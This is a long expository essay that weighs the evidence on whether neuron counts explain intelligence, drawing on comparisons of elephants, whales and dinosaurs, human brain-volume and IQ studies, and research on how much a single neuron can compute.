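Before this count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best predictor of cognitive ability. An elephant has 256 billion neurons in those two regions, and a human has 85 billion. After the count, the team concluded that the number in the cortex mattered instead. Later work narrowed the measure to the parts of the cortex or pallium that combine information from different senses and other sources. A researcher who can choose the region after seeing the counts has a good chance of finding one in which humans rank first.

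The cortex's role in language and reasoning is an independent reason to concentrate on it. The elephant's extra cerebellar neurons may also be specialised for controlling the trunk, which has about 90,000 bundles of muscle according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*. That study found that the cerebellum is relatively larger, by about 15%, in African elephants, which pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, than in Asian elephants, which tend to wrap the trunk around them.

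The trunk can't fully explain such imbalances, because animals without trunks have them too. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, while the elephant has 45, the brown bear 37 and the minke whale 17. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that whales may need the extra neurons to process sound, but they advise caution because bats that navigate by echoes have the usual ratio.

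Behavioural evidence only modestly supports using cortical neuron counts instead. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that elephants are worse than chimpanzees at recognising themselves in a mirror or using tools. Chimpanzees have only slightly more cortical neurons than elephants, so this is a weak test. A fairer test would choose the brain region in advance, count its neurons in other species and then compare how those species perform.

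### How many neurons do whales have?

Whales could provide a stronger test, but estimates of their neuron counts differ by a factor of four or more. Stereologists linked to the Copenhagen laboratory behind the thalamus study estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, about 15 billion in the harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion in the pilot whale, a large dolphin. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) reported that the pilot whale had more neocortical neurons than any other mammal studied, including humans.

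Kazu and colleagues, who use the fractionator, predicted in the same year that whales would have far fewer. Whales share their ancestry with hoofed mammals, and the scaling rule for that group gives only about 3 billion neurons for a pilot whale's cortex. To test this prediction in another species, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues divided the cortex from the right half of a minke whale's brain into 148 blocks and counted the neurons in every block. Doubling the count to cover both halves gave a total of 3.2 billion.

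If the pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number, then either it is more intelligent than we are or cortical neurons alone don't determine intelligence. If it has 3 billion, its count falls between those of monkeys and great apes, and humans still have the most. That would remove a serious counterexample to the theory, but would confirm it only if whales also performed at that level. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that there is little solid behavioural evidence for ranking whales alongside great apes, which also makes it hard to show that they rank lower.

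Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high counts on undersampling. The earlier minke whale study examined only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably fewer than one for each small area sampled. But a small random sample should make an estimate less precise, not consistently too high. The chance error in a count of 215 is about

1 / √215 ≈ 7%

Uneven density across the cortex would add to this, but it would have to add a great deal to produce a fourfold difference. The human estimate that Walløe and colleagues based on only 325 neurons still came close to the fractionator's figure. Undersampling may be part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why the whale estimates would all err in the same direction.

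The fractionator count could also be wrong if the stain missed many whale neurons. The method counted 47 billion other cells in the minke whale's grey matter, so 10 billion unmarked neurons among them might be hard to notice. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that their count of 133 billion other cells in the whole cortex, minus blood vessel cells, is consistent with the stereologists' 98 billion glia. But the 133 billion includes cells in the white matter, so the two figures agree less well if the stereologists counted only grey matter.

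The implied neuron densities suggest that the lower count for the minke whale is more likely to be roughly right, but that count comes from one animal and one method. The lower count, from the fractionator, implies about 2,400 neurons per milligram of grey matter, as expected for a non-primate cortex of this size. The stereological count implies 11,300, which would be exceptional. An older count in the much larger fin whale gave 6,500 to 7,000, between the two.

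Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues preserved the left half of the whale's brain. If stereologists counted its neurons using a larger sample, the two methods could be compared on the same animal. Even an exact count would not settle how intelligent minke whales are, because their neurons have fewer dendritic spines than giraffe neurons and may each do less.

### Estimating neurons in dinosaurs

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated how many neurons dinosaurs had. She used the volume of the skull cavity to estimate brain mass, then converted the mass into a neuron count with a scaling rule from living species. Assuming that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had a brain built like a bird's, she calculated that its telencephalon had about 3 billion neurons. This is similar to the number in a baboon's cortex, and she suggested that *T. rex* might have had cognitive abilities comparable to a baboon's.

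Kai Caspar and colleagues disputed both steps of the calculation in 2024. They argued that the brain of *Tyrannosaurus*, like that of adult crocodiles, would not have filled the skull cavity, and that its neurons may have been packed as sparsely as those of living reptiles. On those assumptions, the animal had only a few hundred million neurons in its telencephalon.

The choice of rule makes a large difference even for living mammals. Someone who had only a blesbok's skull and used the primate rule would estimate about five times as many neurons as the animal has. Fossils don't preserve neurons, so we can't count them to find out which rule fits a dinosaur.

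Caspar and colleagues also rejected inferring a dinosaur's intelligence from its estimated neuron count. They recommended combining evidence from its anatomy, its fossil tracks and the behaviour of its living relatives.

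## Do people with more neurons score higher on intelligence tests?

People with more neurons probably score slightly higher on intelligence tests, but the evidence is indirect. Comparing people avoids some of the problems of comparing species, because all human brains share the same basic layout. But researchers can count a person's neurons only after death, and few of the people whose neurons they have counted had taken an intelligence test.

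*The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers* (Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues, 2023) reports neuron counts from the cortex of 43 people who had died in São Paulo. To rule out dementia, the researchers interviewed someone who had known each person well. This kind of screening can't show which of the healthy people were better at reasoning.

One study does have both neuron counts and test scores. *Locus coeruleus cellular and molecular pathology during the progression of Alzheimer’s disease* examined a small nucleus in the brainstem that supplies much of the brain with noradrenaline, a chemical involved in attention. The number of neurons there had a correlation of 0.7 with people's combined score on 17 tests they had taken before they died. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

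That is a strong correlation, but Alzheimer's disease kills neurons in this nucleus and also damages the rest of the brain, so the count may mostly reflect how far the disease had advanced. Most of the correlations held when the researchers left out the people with dementia, but the remaining group still included some with mild memory problems. The study is therefore weak evidence about differences between healthy people.

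### How much do healthy adults vary?

*Neocortical neuron number in humans* (Pakkenberg and Gundersen, 1997) reported the Danish neuron counts mentioned earlier. The 94 brains came from the general population, and the person with the most neurons in the neocortex (32 billion) had 2.2 times as many as the person with the fewest (14.7 billion). Counting errors probably exaggerate the extremes, but this is almost as large as the difference between humans and chimpanzees, since the average human has about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. The number of cortical neurons therefore can't be the only reason that human and chimpanzee abilities differ.

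Men in the study averaged about 4 billion more neurons than women, with a lot of overlap. Body size made no difference to the count. Most psychologists find little or no average difference between men and women in general intelligence, the ability that different mental tests have in common, though some report a small advantage for men. Test designers often drop or balance questions that favour one sex, so the similar averages result partly from test design. Even so, if neuron number had a large effect on intelligence, a gap of 4 billion should still produce a noticeable difference in scores.

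The gap itself may not be real, however. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues used the isotropic fractionator and found almost the same number of cortical neurons in men (10.3 billion) as in women (10.0 billion). They had only 11 women, but from the spread they report one can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference:

0.3 ± 1.2 billion neurons

A gap proportional to the Danish one would be about 1.7 billion neurons, just outside this interval. The team left out the inner part of the temporal lobe, where an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers*, had found 34% more neurons in men. That region has fewer than 2 billion cells of all kinds, so including it would probably not restore most of the gap. Until researchers agree whether men have more neurons, comparing the sexes can't settle whether neuron count matters for intelligence.

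Aging shows more clearly that test performance can change considerably with little or no change in the number of neurons. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found no relationship between age and the number of cortical neurons in people aged 25 to 87, and Pakkenberg and Gundersen found a loss of only about 10% over adult life. Over the same decades, people get slower at processing information and worse at holding it in mind, while their vocabulary tends to grow. Age may affect other cells more, since Castro-Fonseca's team also found that the frontal lobe lost about a quarter of its non-neuronal cells.

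### Do people with larger brains score higher?

Researchers can measure living people's brain volume with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and give the same people intelligence tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ in healthy people.

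IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average can expect an IQ about 3.6 points above average. If we picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58% of the time. Brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores.

The correlation depends somewhat on which studies researchers include and how they analyse them. When Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis with many reasonable combinations of these choices, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, but was no higher than 0.26 in three-quarters of cases. The earliest MRI study had reported 0.51, and estimates have tended to fall since. *Brain volume and intelligence*, a smaller analysis, corrected for samples that covered too narrow a range of ability and estimated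 the correlation at 0.31, or 0.39 for the best tests. The correlation is weak to moderate on any of these estimates, but almost certainly not zero.

The link between brain volume and IQ may not be entirely causal, because a wealthy family might give its children both better nutrition and better schooling. Comparing siblings removes many of these differences. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier sibling studies found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. Those studies each had fewer than 100 people, too few to detect a weak correlation reliably. In a sample of about 1,000, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 within families. So family background probably explains some of the link, but not all of it.

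The correlation also fails to carry over from individuals to the sexes. Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 among healthy men and the same among healthy women. In the Brazilian study, men's brains were 169 grams heavier on average, or about 1.5 standard deviations. If a heavier brain raised IQ equally in all circumstances, men should be ahead by roughly

0.26 × 1.5 × 15 ≈ 6 points

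Few psychologists believe the difference is that large. Either women's brains make up for their smaller size in some other way, or volume is partly a marker for something else that affects intelligence.

### Why is brain volume a weak substitute for neuron count?

*Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* points out that neurons' cell bodies take up only a small part of the cortex's volume. Most of it consists of axons and dendrites, and dendrites can keep growing into old age. Two people could therefore have equal numbers of neurons but different volumes of cortex. The link between brain volume and IQ is commonly explained by larger brains having more neurons, but that may not be the only reason for it.

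Neuron density also differs between people. Walløe and colleagues report that in the frontal cortex of Danish men, volume and density each have a standard deviation equal to 18% of their average. If the two vary independently, each accounts for half of the variation in neuron number, and the correlation between volume and neuron number is the square root of a half, or about 0.7.

This gives a rough idea of how neuron number might relate to IQ. Suppose volume predicts IQ only because larger brains have more neurons. The correlation between neuron number and IQ must then be stronger than the one for volume, which is an imperfect measure of neuron number:

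0.24 / 0.7 ≈ 0.34

Now suppose that volume itself is what matters, whatever it consists of. People with more neurons would still score a little higher, because they tend to have larger brains:

0.24 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

On these assumptions, someone with a neuron count one standard deviation above average would have an IQ 2.5 to 5 points above average. Both estimates rely on figures from one part of the cortex, and the true correlation could be outside this range if neuron density affects intelligence too.

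A direct test would need about 65 brains from people with known IQs to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.34, and about 270 to detect one of 0.17. The 94 Danish brains would have been enough to test for the larger correlation if the people they came from had taken IQ tests.

### Do people with higher scores have denser or larger neurons?

Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, used a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water in the brain to estimate how much of the cortex consists of dendrites and axons, and how widely these spread out in different directions. This is possible because water inside a thin fibre moves mainly along it. They scanned 259 healthy adults in Germany and analysed existing scans of 498 in the United States. In both groups, people who did better on a test of abstract reasoning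 had slightly larger cortices, with less densely packed and less widely spread fibres.

When surgeons treat epilepsy or a tumour deep in the brain, they sometimes have to remove healthy cortex to reach it. In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (2018), Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues in Amsterdam studied living neurons in tissue removed this way from the temporal lobes of 46 patients who had taken IQ tests shortly before surgery. They traced the dendrites of 72 pyramidal cells from 25 of the patients. Patients with higher IQs had neurons with longer dendrites and more branches.

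Neurons from patients with higher IQs also produced faster electrical signals. A neuron's signal is a brief jump in voltage, which becomes less steep when the neuron fires repeatedly. At 20 to 40 signals a second, the signals of neurons from patients with IQs above 100 kept an average of 84% of their initial steepness, compared with 74% for patients with lower IQs. In the team's computer simulations, neurons with larger dendrites could respond to faster changes in their inputs.

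Heyer, Wilbers and colleagues at the same laboratory later found that layers 2 and 3 of the cortex were thicker in patients with higher verbal IQs, but only on the left side, which is usually more important for language. They reported this in a preprint, *Expansion of cortical layers 2 and 3 in human left temporal cortex*, later published as *Verbal and General IQ Associate with Supragranular Layer Thickness and Cell Properties* (2021).

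| Study | People | What researchers measured | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genç and colleagues | 259 and 498 healthy adults | Volume of the cortex | 0.20 and 0.19 |
| Same study | Same people | Density of dendrites and axons | −0.13 and −0.10 |
| Same study | Same people | Spread of dendrites and axons | −0.21 and −0.15 |
| Goriounova and colleagues | 25 patients | Total dendrite length per neuron | 0.51 |
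| Same study | 31 patients | Steepness of signals during rapid firing | 0.46 |
| Heyer and colleagues | 16 patients | Thickness of layers 2 and 3, left side | 0.8 |

The largest correlations come from the smallest samples. The correlation of 0.51 is based on 25 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.75, so the real relationship could be fairly weak. The researchers typically had only two or three neurons from each person. The patients were also unusual. In the 2018 study, 41 of the 46 were taking epilepsy drugs, and in the later one the average verbal IQ was 90. Goriounova and colleagues found no link between their results and the patients' medical histories, but a sample this small could miss one.

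The studies appear to conflict, because higher scores went with sparser dendrites in the scans and longer ones under the microscope. But the scans estimate how much fibre there is in a given volume, while the tissue studies measure the dendrites of single neurons. For dendrites, the two are related as follows:

dendrite length per unit volume = neuron density × dendrite length per neuron

If neurons are larger but further apart, each can have more dendrite while a given volume of tissue contains less. For example, layers 2 and 3 were about 33% thicker in Heyer's patients with verbal IQs above 90 than in those below 90. If the thicker layers have no extra neurons, their neuron density is 25% lower. If each neuron's dendrites are also 20% longer, the length of dendrite per unit volume is 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9 times that in the thinner layers, or 10% lower.

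Goriounova and colleagues suggested this kind of explanation, and Heyer and colleagues found some support for it. In a separate group of 16 patients, Heyer's team found that thicker layers had larger neurons at lower density, and concluded that the patients had similar numbers of neurons in layer 3. However, they did not compare density with test scores in this group.

Genç and colleagues interpreted their results differently, suggesting that people with higher scores have more neurons but smaller, less branched dendrites, perhaps because pruning has removed unnecessary connections. The Amsterdam results contradict the claim about smaller dendrites, at least in the temporal lobe. But larger, more branched neurons don't obviously explain why the fibres were less widely spread in the scans. The scans also covered the whole cortex and couldn't distinguish dendrites from axons, so the two sets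 of results may reflect different things.

If Heyer and colleagues are right, people with higher verbal IQs have a thicker cortex because their neurons are larger, not because they have more of them. In the tissue studied, higher ability seems to go with lower neuron density. These people could still have more neurons in total if their cortex also covered a larger area, which the study did not measure.

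### What can autism and Down syndrome show?

Some conditions involve much larger differences in neuron number than those between most healthy people. MDedge's *Autistic Brains Have an Excess of Prefrontal Neurons* (2011) reports a study by Eric Courchesne and colleagues, who used stereology to count neurons in two large parts of the prefrontal cortex in 13 boys who had died between the ages of 2 and 16. The seven autistic boys had an average of 1.94 billion neurons there, 67% more than the average of 1.16 billion in the other six.

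The autistic boys had a wide range of intellectual abilities, so a large surplus of prefrontal neurons doesn't guarantee high general intelligence. Autism also affects how the brain develops and connects, so we can't conclude that the extra neurons were useless or harmful. Seven boys are also too few to tell whether those with the most neurons were the most able.

The autistic boys' brains were about 18% heavier than is typical for their age, whereas the researchers would have expected them to be 29% heavier based on the usual relationship between neuron number and brain weight. They also reported that measuring neuron density would not have revealed the extra neurons. Both findings are further reasons not to use brain size or neuron density as a substitute for counting neurons.

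The 67% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 13 brains. The amygdala study described earlier also found more neurons than usual in autistic children, but fewer than usual in autistic adults. A surplus in childhood may therefore not last, but the prefrontal study could not test this because it included no adults.

By contrast, in the study by Karlsen and colleagues described earlier, all four women with Down syndrome had fewer neurons in the mediodorsal thalamus than any of the women without it. The shortage was about equal for large and small neurons, and the number of glia did not differ significantly. This shortage may not explain the women's lower ability, because their cortex was also only about half the normal size. Their average age was 69, and people with Down syndrome often develop brain changes like those of Alzheimer's disease much earlier than that. Karlsen and colleagues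 could not tell whether the missing neurons had never formed or had died later.

*Altered patterning of trisomy 21 interneuron progenitors* avoided most of this problem by studying males aged 15 to 35. In part of the temporal cortex, the four with Down syndrome had fewer interneurons, which mainly inhibit nearby cells, than four others of similar age. At least some of the shortage therefore probably arises during development. But the extra chromosome that causes Down syndrome also affects synapses and dendrites, so the intellectual disability can't be attributed to the missing neurons alone.

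## What besides the number of neurons affects what a brain can do?

A brain's abilities also depend on how much each neuron can compute, how many synapses it has, how quickly signals travel and what the brain has learned. Brains with different numbers of neurons usually differ in these ways too, and a newborn's brain differs from an adult's in all four.

### Why would more neurons help?

In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why more neurons should make a brain more intelligent. It's easy to see how extra neurons could store extra facts, but less obvious why 150 billion neurons should be better than 100 billion at solving the puzzles in an IQ test, which may give someone a minute to find the rule behind an unfamiliar grid of shapes.

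Alexander prefers to explain the advantage of a larger brain by how its neurons share concepts. A brain has more concepts than neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several. With more neurons the concepts overlap less, and the brain may be able to test more possible solutions to a puzzle before it loses track. He doubts that a larger brain does better because it has more stored patterns to compare with the puzzle, since people who practise on thousands of such puzzles improve only a little, and a very gifted person who has seen far fewer still beats them.

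Alexander offers this as a guess, but research on memory supports the part about overlap. If each experience activates a random 30% of the neurons in a region, two unrelated experiences will share about 30% of their active neurons, so learning about one may disturb the memory of the other. If each experience activates only 3%, the overlap falls to 3%. A region of 100 neurons couldn't work this way, because only three would be active at a time, but a region of a million would have 30,000 active. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, has four to five times as many neurons as the area that supplies its input, and typically only 2 to 4% of them respond to any one experience.

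David Marr and James Albus proposed a similar role for the cerebellum's granule cells. Imagine a granule cell that fires only when three particular input fibres are active together. If two patterns of input share half of their active fibres, the chance that a cell responding to the first pattern also responds to the second is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The patterns overlap by half in the input fibres but by only an eighth in the granule cells, which makes it easier to learn a different response to each pattern. Reducing the overlap this way takes a huge number of cells. Covering every combination of three fibres from just 100 would take 161,700 cells.

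Granule cells outnumber their input fibres by about 200 to one, according to *GluA4 facilitates cerebellar expansion coding and enables associative memory formation*. In the same study, weakening the synapses in a computer model of this layer, to match mice that lack part of a receptor, made the model worse at separating patterns. Extra neurons are therefore useful only if their inputs can excite them properly. Real granule cells also share inputs more often than chance would predict, according to *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, so their patterns may overlap more than in this example.

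A friend of Alexander's suggested that a network with more units than it needs is also likely to find a good solution sooner, because it can represent one in many different ways. It can also try many rough guesses at once and gradually give more weight to the better ones. This is a plausible account of how artificial networks learn, but nobody has shown that it explains differences between people.

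### How much can one neuron compute?

The units in most artificial networks do little more than add up their weighted inputs, like the model neurons in the memory network described earlier. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how many of these units are needed to imitate one cortical neuron.

The researchers used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They sent random signals to synapses all over its dendrites, recorded when it fired, and trained artificial networks to predict its firing to the nearest millisecond from the same signals. They first checked the method on a much simpler model neuron that only adds up its inputs, and one artificial unit was enough to imitate it.

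Predicting when the pyramidal cell would fire took a network with seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in total. Given a moment when the cell fired and another when it didn't, the network rated the first as more likely to contain a signal 99.1% of the time. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapses that let current into the cell. They let in much more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether nearby synapses are active. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single layer of 128 units imitated it just as well.

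ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute in Jerusalem, summarises the result as one cortical neuron requiring around 600 to 900 artificial ones. Multiplying the brain's neuron count by 900 would be a mistake, though. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound, because a smaller network might do as well with better training. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that four layers performed almost as well as seven. The artificial network is also more adjustable than the neuron. Training can change all 9.2 million of its parameters, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning in the real cell changes only its synapses, which correspond to the network's first layer.

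A cell can be hard to imitate without doing anything useful. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) therefore searched for synapse strengths and positions that would let a model of the same type of rat cell perform set tasks. The model learned to classify images and sounds much more accurately than simpler model neurons did. It could also tell whether an odd or even number of ten inputs were on. A unit that only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold can't do this even with two inputs. These results show what one neuron could do with ideal settings, but real neurons may never reach such settings, because the search used a mathematical method that brains may have no equivalent of.

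Recordings from real neurons suggest that they usually do something simpler. The physicist Christopher Lynn found that a model in which each input affects the neuron independently of the others explains most of the variation in when neurons fire. Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026) compares this with the first mathematical model of a neuron, from 1943. Lynn's finding is compatible with the simulations, because a cell capable of complicated computations may not perform them most of the time, so its maximum capability shouldn't be taken as its normal contribution.

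### Are human neurons more powerful?

Human cortical neurons are probably more complex than those of rats. In Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the comparison uses a fixed artificial network with three layers. The worse the network imitates a neuron, the higher the neuron's score for complexity:

score = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − accuracy)) / 2

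Accuracy here is measured the same way as the 99.1% for the rat cell. A score of 0 means 99.9% accuracy, and a score of 1 means 90%.

Models of 12 human neurons had an average score of 0.38, while models of 12 rat neurons averaged 0.22. These scores correspond to accuracies of about 99.4% and 99.7%, so the network imitated both kinds very well, though its error was about twice as large for human neurons. The gap narrowed when the team gave the human models rat synapses, so it comes partly from the synapses and partly from the shape of the cells.

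*PNAS* published this research in July 2026. *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), a statement from the Hebrew University, presents it as a challenge to the view that intelligence comes mainly from the number of neurons and their connections. A comparison with rats isn't enough to support that claim. The total surface area of a cell's dendrites explained 74% of the variation in scores. Other large mammals also have large neurons, and elephants' are six times as large as ours, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. If surface area matters this much, an elephant's neurons could score at least as high as a human's.

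Human neurons may have other advantages. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews models in which a human cell could produce about 25 separate electrical spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. By a formula based on the number of synapses and of dendritic compartments that can spike separately, the human cell has ten times the memory capacity of the rat cell. Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, and rat cells of the same type lack the electrical current that makes this possible. Researchers have not shown how much any of this adds to what a whole brain can do.

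Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, studied the tradeoff between the number of neurons and their complexity, using artificial networks whose units had an adjustable amount of internal memory. The networks had to add pairs of spoken digits or predict the next character in Wikipedia articles. Performance improved with more units and with more complex ones. When the total number of parameters was fixed, the best networks had a moderate number of moderately complex units.

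After quadrupling the budget for the text task, the team got the best results by increasing both the number of units and the memory cells in each, from 512 units with 15 cells to 1,024 units with 25. They explain that extra units increasingly duplicate one another's signals, while extra complexity within a unit eventually stops making its signal clearer. These networks are much smaller than a brain, so the best numbers won't carry over. But the results show why two networks can't be ranked by neuron count alone when their units differ in complexity.

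### How many synapses does each neuron have?

A granule cell in the cerebellum has on average four short dendrites, each with one input, according to *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development*. A pyramidal cell in the upper layers of the human cortex has about 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses, compared with about 10,000 in rodents, according to *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*. Each cell counts as one neuron, although the human pyramidal cell has at least 5,000 times as many inputs as the granule cell.

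This changes the picture of where the brain's resources are. Using the fractionator's count, the inputs to all the granule cells come to

69 billion × 4 = 276 billion synapses

The human cortex has about 100 trillion dendritic spines, according to *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*. That is about 360 times the number of synapses calculated for the cerebellum, even though the cortex has fewer than a quarter as many neurons. The cerebellar figure is too low because it leaves out the synapses that granule cells form on Purkinje cells and other neurons. The cortical figure is also rough, since it implies an average of about 6,000 spines per neuron, far below the estimate for a large pyramidal cell.

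Having few inputs helps granule cells respond to different patterns from one another. If each cell received signals from thousands of fibres, many would respond to the same patterns, and much of the benefit of having so many cells would disappear. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* notes that several other brain structures that seem to separate patterns also use cells with few inputs.

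### How quickly do signals travel?

The delay between two parts of the brain depends on the length and speed of the axons that connect them:

delay = distance / speed

*Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* used stimulation during brain surgery to estimate that signals travel through the human brain at about 13.2 metres per second. The estimate is rough, since distance explained only about 5% of the variation in delays. At that speed, a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 13 centimetres across a human brain, so two regions that far apart could exchange about 50 round trips a second. A signal at the same speed would take less than a millisecond to travel 1 centimetre across a rat's brain.

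Signals take about as long to travel between the two halves of a rat's brain as they do in a human's, despite the shorter distance, because many of the rat's axons are slower. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* cites delays of 4 to 11 milliseconds in rats. If the route is 1 centimetre long and takes 8 milliseconds, the signal's average speed is 1.25 metres per second. The axons must be somewhat faster than that, since the measured delay includes the time neurons take to respond.

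Large brains avoid long delays with wider axons and with myelin, the fatty insulation that glia wrap around them. Both take up space. Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. To cross a brain twice as wide in the same time, an axon would have to be four times as wide. Since it would also be twice as long, its volume would increase by a factor of

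4 × 4 × 2 = 32

This rule fits axons without myelin. With myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, and the volume would increase only eightfold.

If every axon grew even eightfold, a large brain would be mostly wiring. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most axons are about as thin in large brains as in small ones, but that large brains add a few thick ones. The widest it found measured 9 micrometres in a human and 6.5 in a macaque. According to *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, the extra width doesn't fully make up for the longer distances. This may be one reason the two halves of a large brain specialise in different tasks, since each half can then do more of its work without waiting for the other.

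### Wiring and energy

Adding neurons also makes it harder to keep them connected. In a brain with 10 million neurons, a neuron with 10,000 partners connects directly to 0.1% of the others. In a brain with a billion neurons, the same number of partners is only 0.001%. To keep the share at 0.1%, every neuron would need a million partners.

Larger brains instead form groups of neurons with many connections inside each group and few long ones between groups. The long connections seem to matter a lot. Scientific American describes a 2014 study in which people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate steps tended to have higher IQs. In a 2009 study of 29 people, those with faster communication between areas had better working memory. Neither result shows that better wiring caused the higher scores, and the 2009 sample was small. Still, two brains with the same number of neurons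 could differ in how well distant regions work together.

All this signalling uses energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and in newborns the share is about 65%. Communication accounts for four fifths of the cortex's energy use. If a brain doubled its neurons without getting more energy, each neuron would get half as much, so it would have to fire less often or maintain fewer connections.

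Herculano-Houzel has argued that diet limited the number of neurons our ancestors could have. Great apes already spend up to eight hours a day finding food, and she believes cooking provided the extra calories for a larger brain. On this view, an animal's neuron count depends partly on how much energy is available for its brain.

### Learning

The model neuron that classified images could also be set up to classify sounds by changing only the strengths and positions of its synapses, not its dendrites. Similarly, two people with the same number of neurons could have very different skills because they have learned different things.

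Learning may also take place in separate parts of a neuron. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Attila Losonczy and colleagues recorded electrical activity in neurons in the hippocampus while mice explored a virtual environment for rewards. When the researchers moved the rewards, some dendrites kept information about the old locations. When they changed the whole environment, dendrites far from the cell body were the first to represent the new reward locations, and the cell body did so later.

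If dendrites can store information separately, a neuron may be able to learn something new without losing what it learned before. However, neurons in this part of the hippocampus have many connections with each other, and Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, pointed out that some of the apparently independent activity could come from the surrounding network. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much computing the dendrites did themselves.

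### Is it better to pack neurons tightly?

Packing neurons more tightly shortens the distance between them but leaves each one less room for dendrites and synapses. It can therefore help or harm a brain, depending on whether the brain needs shorter distances or more room for connections.

The average spacing between neurons changes with the cube root of the volume each one occupies. Human grey matter has about 5.7 times as many neurons per milligram as an elephant's, so neurons in the elephant's cortex are about

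∛5.7 ≈ 1.8

times as far apart. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth believes that slow communication over these distances puts elephants at a disadvantage. He and Ursula Dicke concluded in 2005 that the best predictor of intelligence across species was the number of cortical neurons combined with the speed of their activity.

Human grey matter has a much lower density of neurons than mouse grey matter, with nearly six times as much tissue per neuron. Some of this extra space holds larger dendrites. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the total dendrite length per pyramidal cell in the cortex's upper layers is 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. *Of mice and men* reconstructed these layers by computer and found that human neurons formed more complex networks than mouse neurons despite being much further apart. The study attributes this to human dendrites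 branching more densely near the cell body.

Larger dendrites can also offset part of the delay from longer distances. Shapira and colleagues report that the route from one cell body to the next averages 385 micrometres in humans and 262 in rats, but that signals travel along the main dendrite at 0.9 metres per second in humans and 0.7 in rats. At these speeds, the whole route would take 0.43 milliseconds in humans and 0.37 in rats. The human route is 47% longer but would take only 14% more time. Part of the route is axon, where speeds differ, so these times are approximate.

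Neurons also can't shrink indefinitely. They signal using tiny channels that sometimes open by accident, and a thin axon has so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to use at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

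The best density also depends on the type of neuron. The granule cell layer is the most densely packed part of the brain, which suits cells with four inputs each. A cortex packed as tightly would have no room for pyramidal cells with 20,000 inputs each.

### What else differs between a baby and an adult?

The thalamus objection compares newborns with adults, who differ in almost everything discussed above. The table uses the counts and estimates from earlier sections to show how much some of these factors change from birth to adulthood.

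| | Adult figure as a multiple of the newborn's |
|---|---|
| Neurons in the mediodorsal thalamus | 0.57 |
| Neurons in the neocortex | 0.95–1.15 |
| Granule cells in the cerebellum (since one month) | 6–9 |
| Synapses per neuron in the neocortex | About 3 |
| Glia in the neocortex | 5–7 |
| Brain weight | 3.2 |

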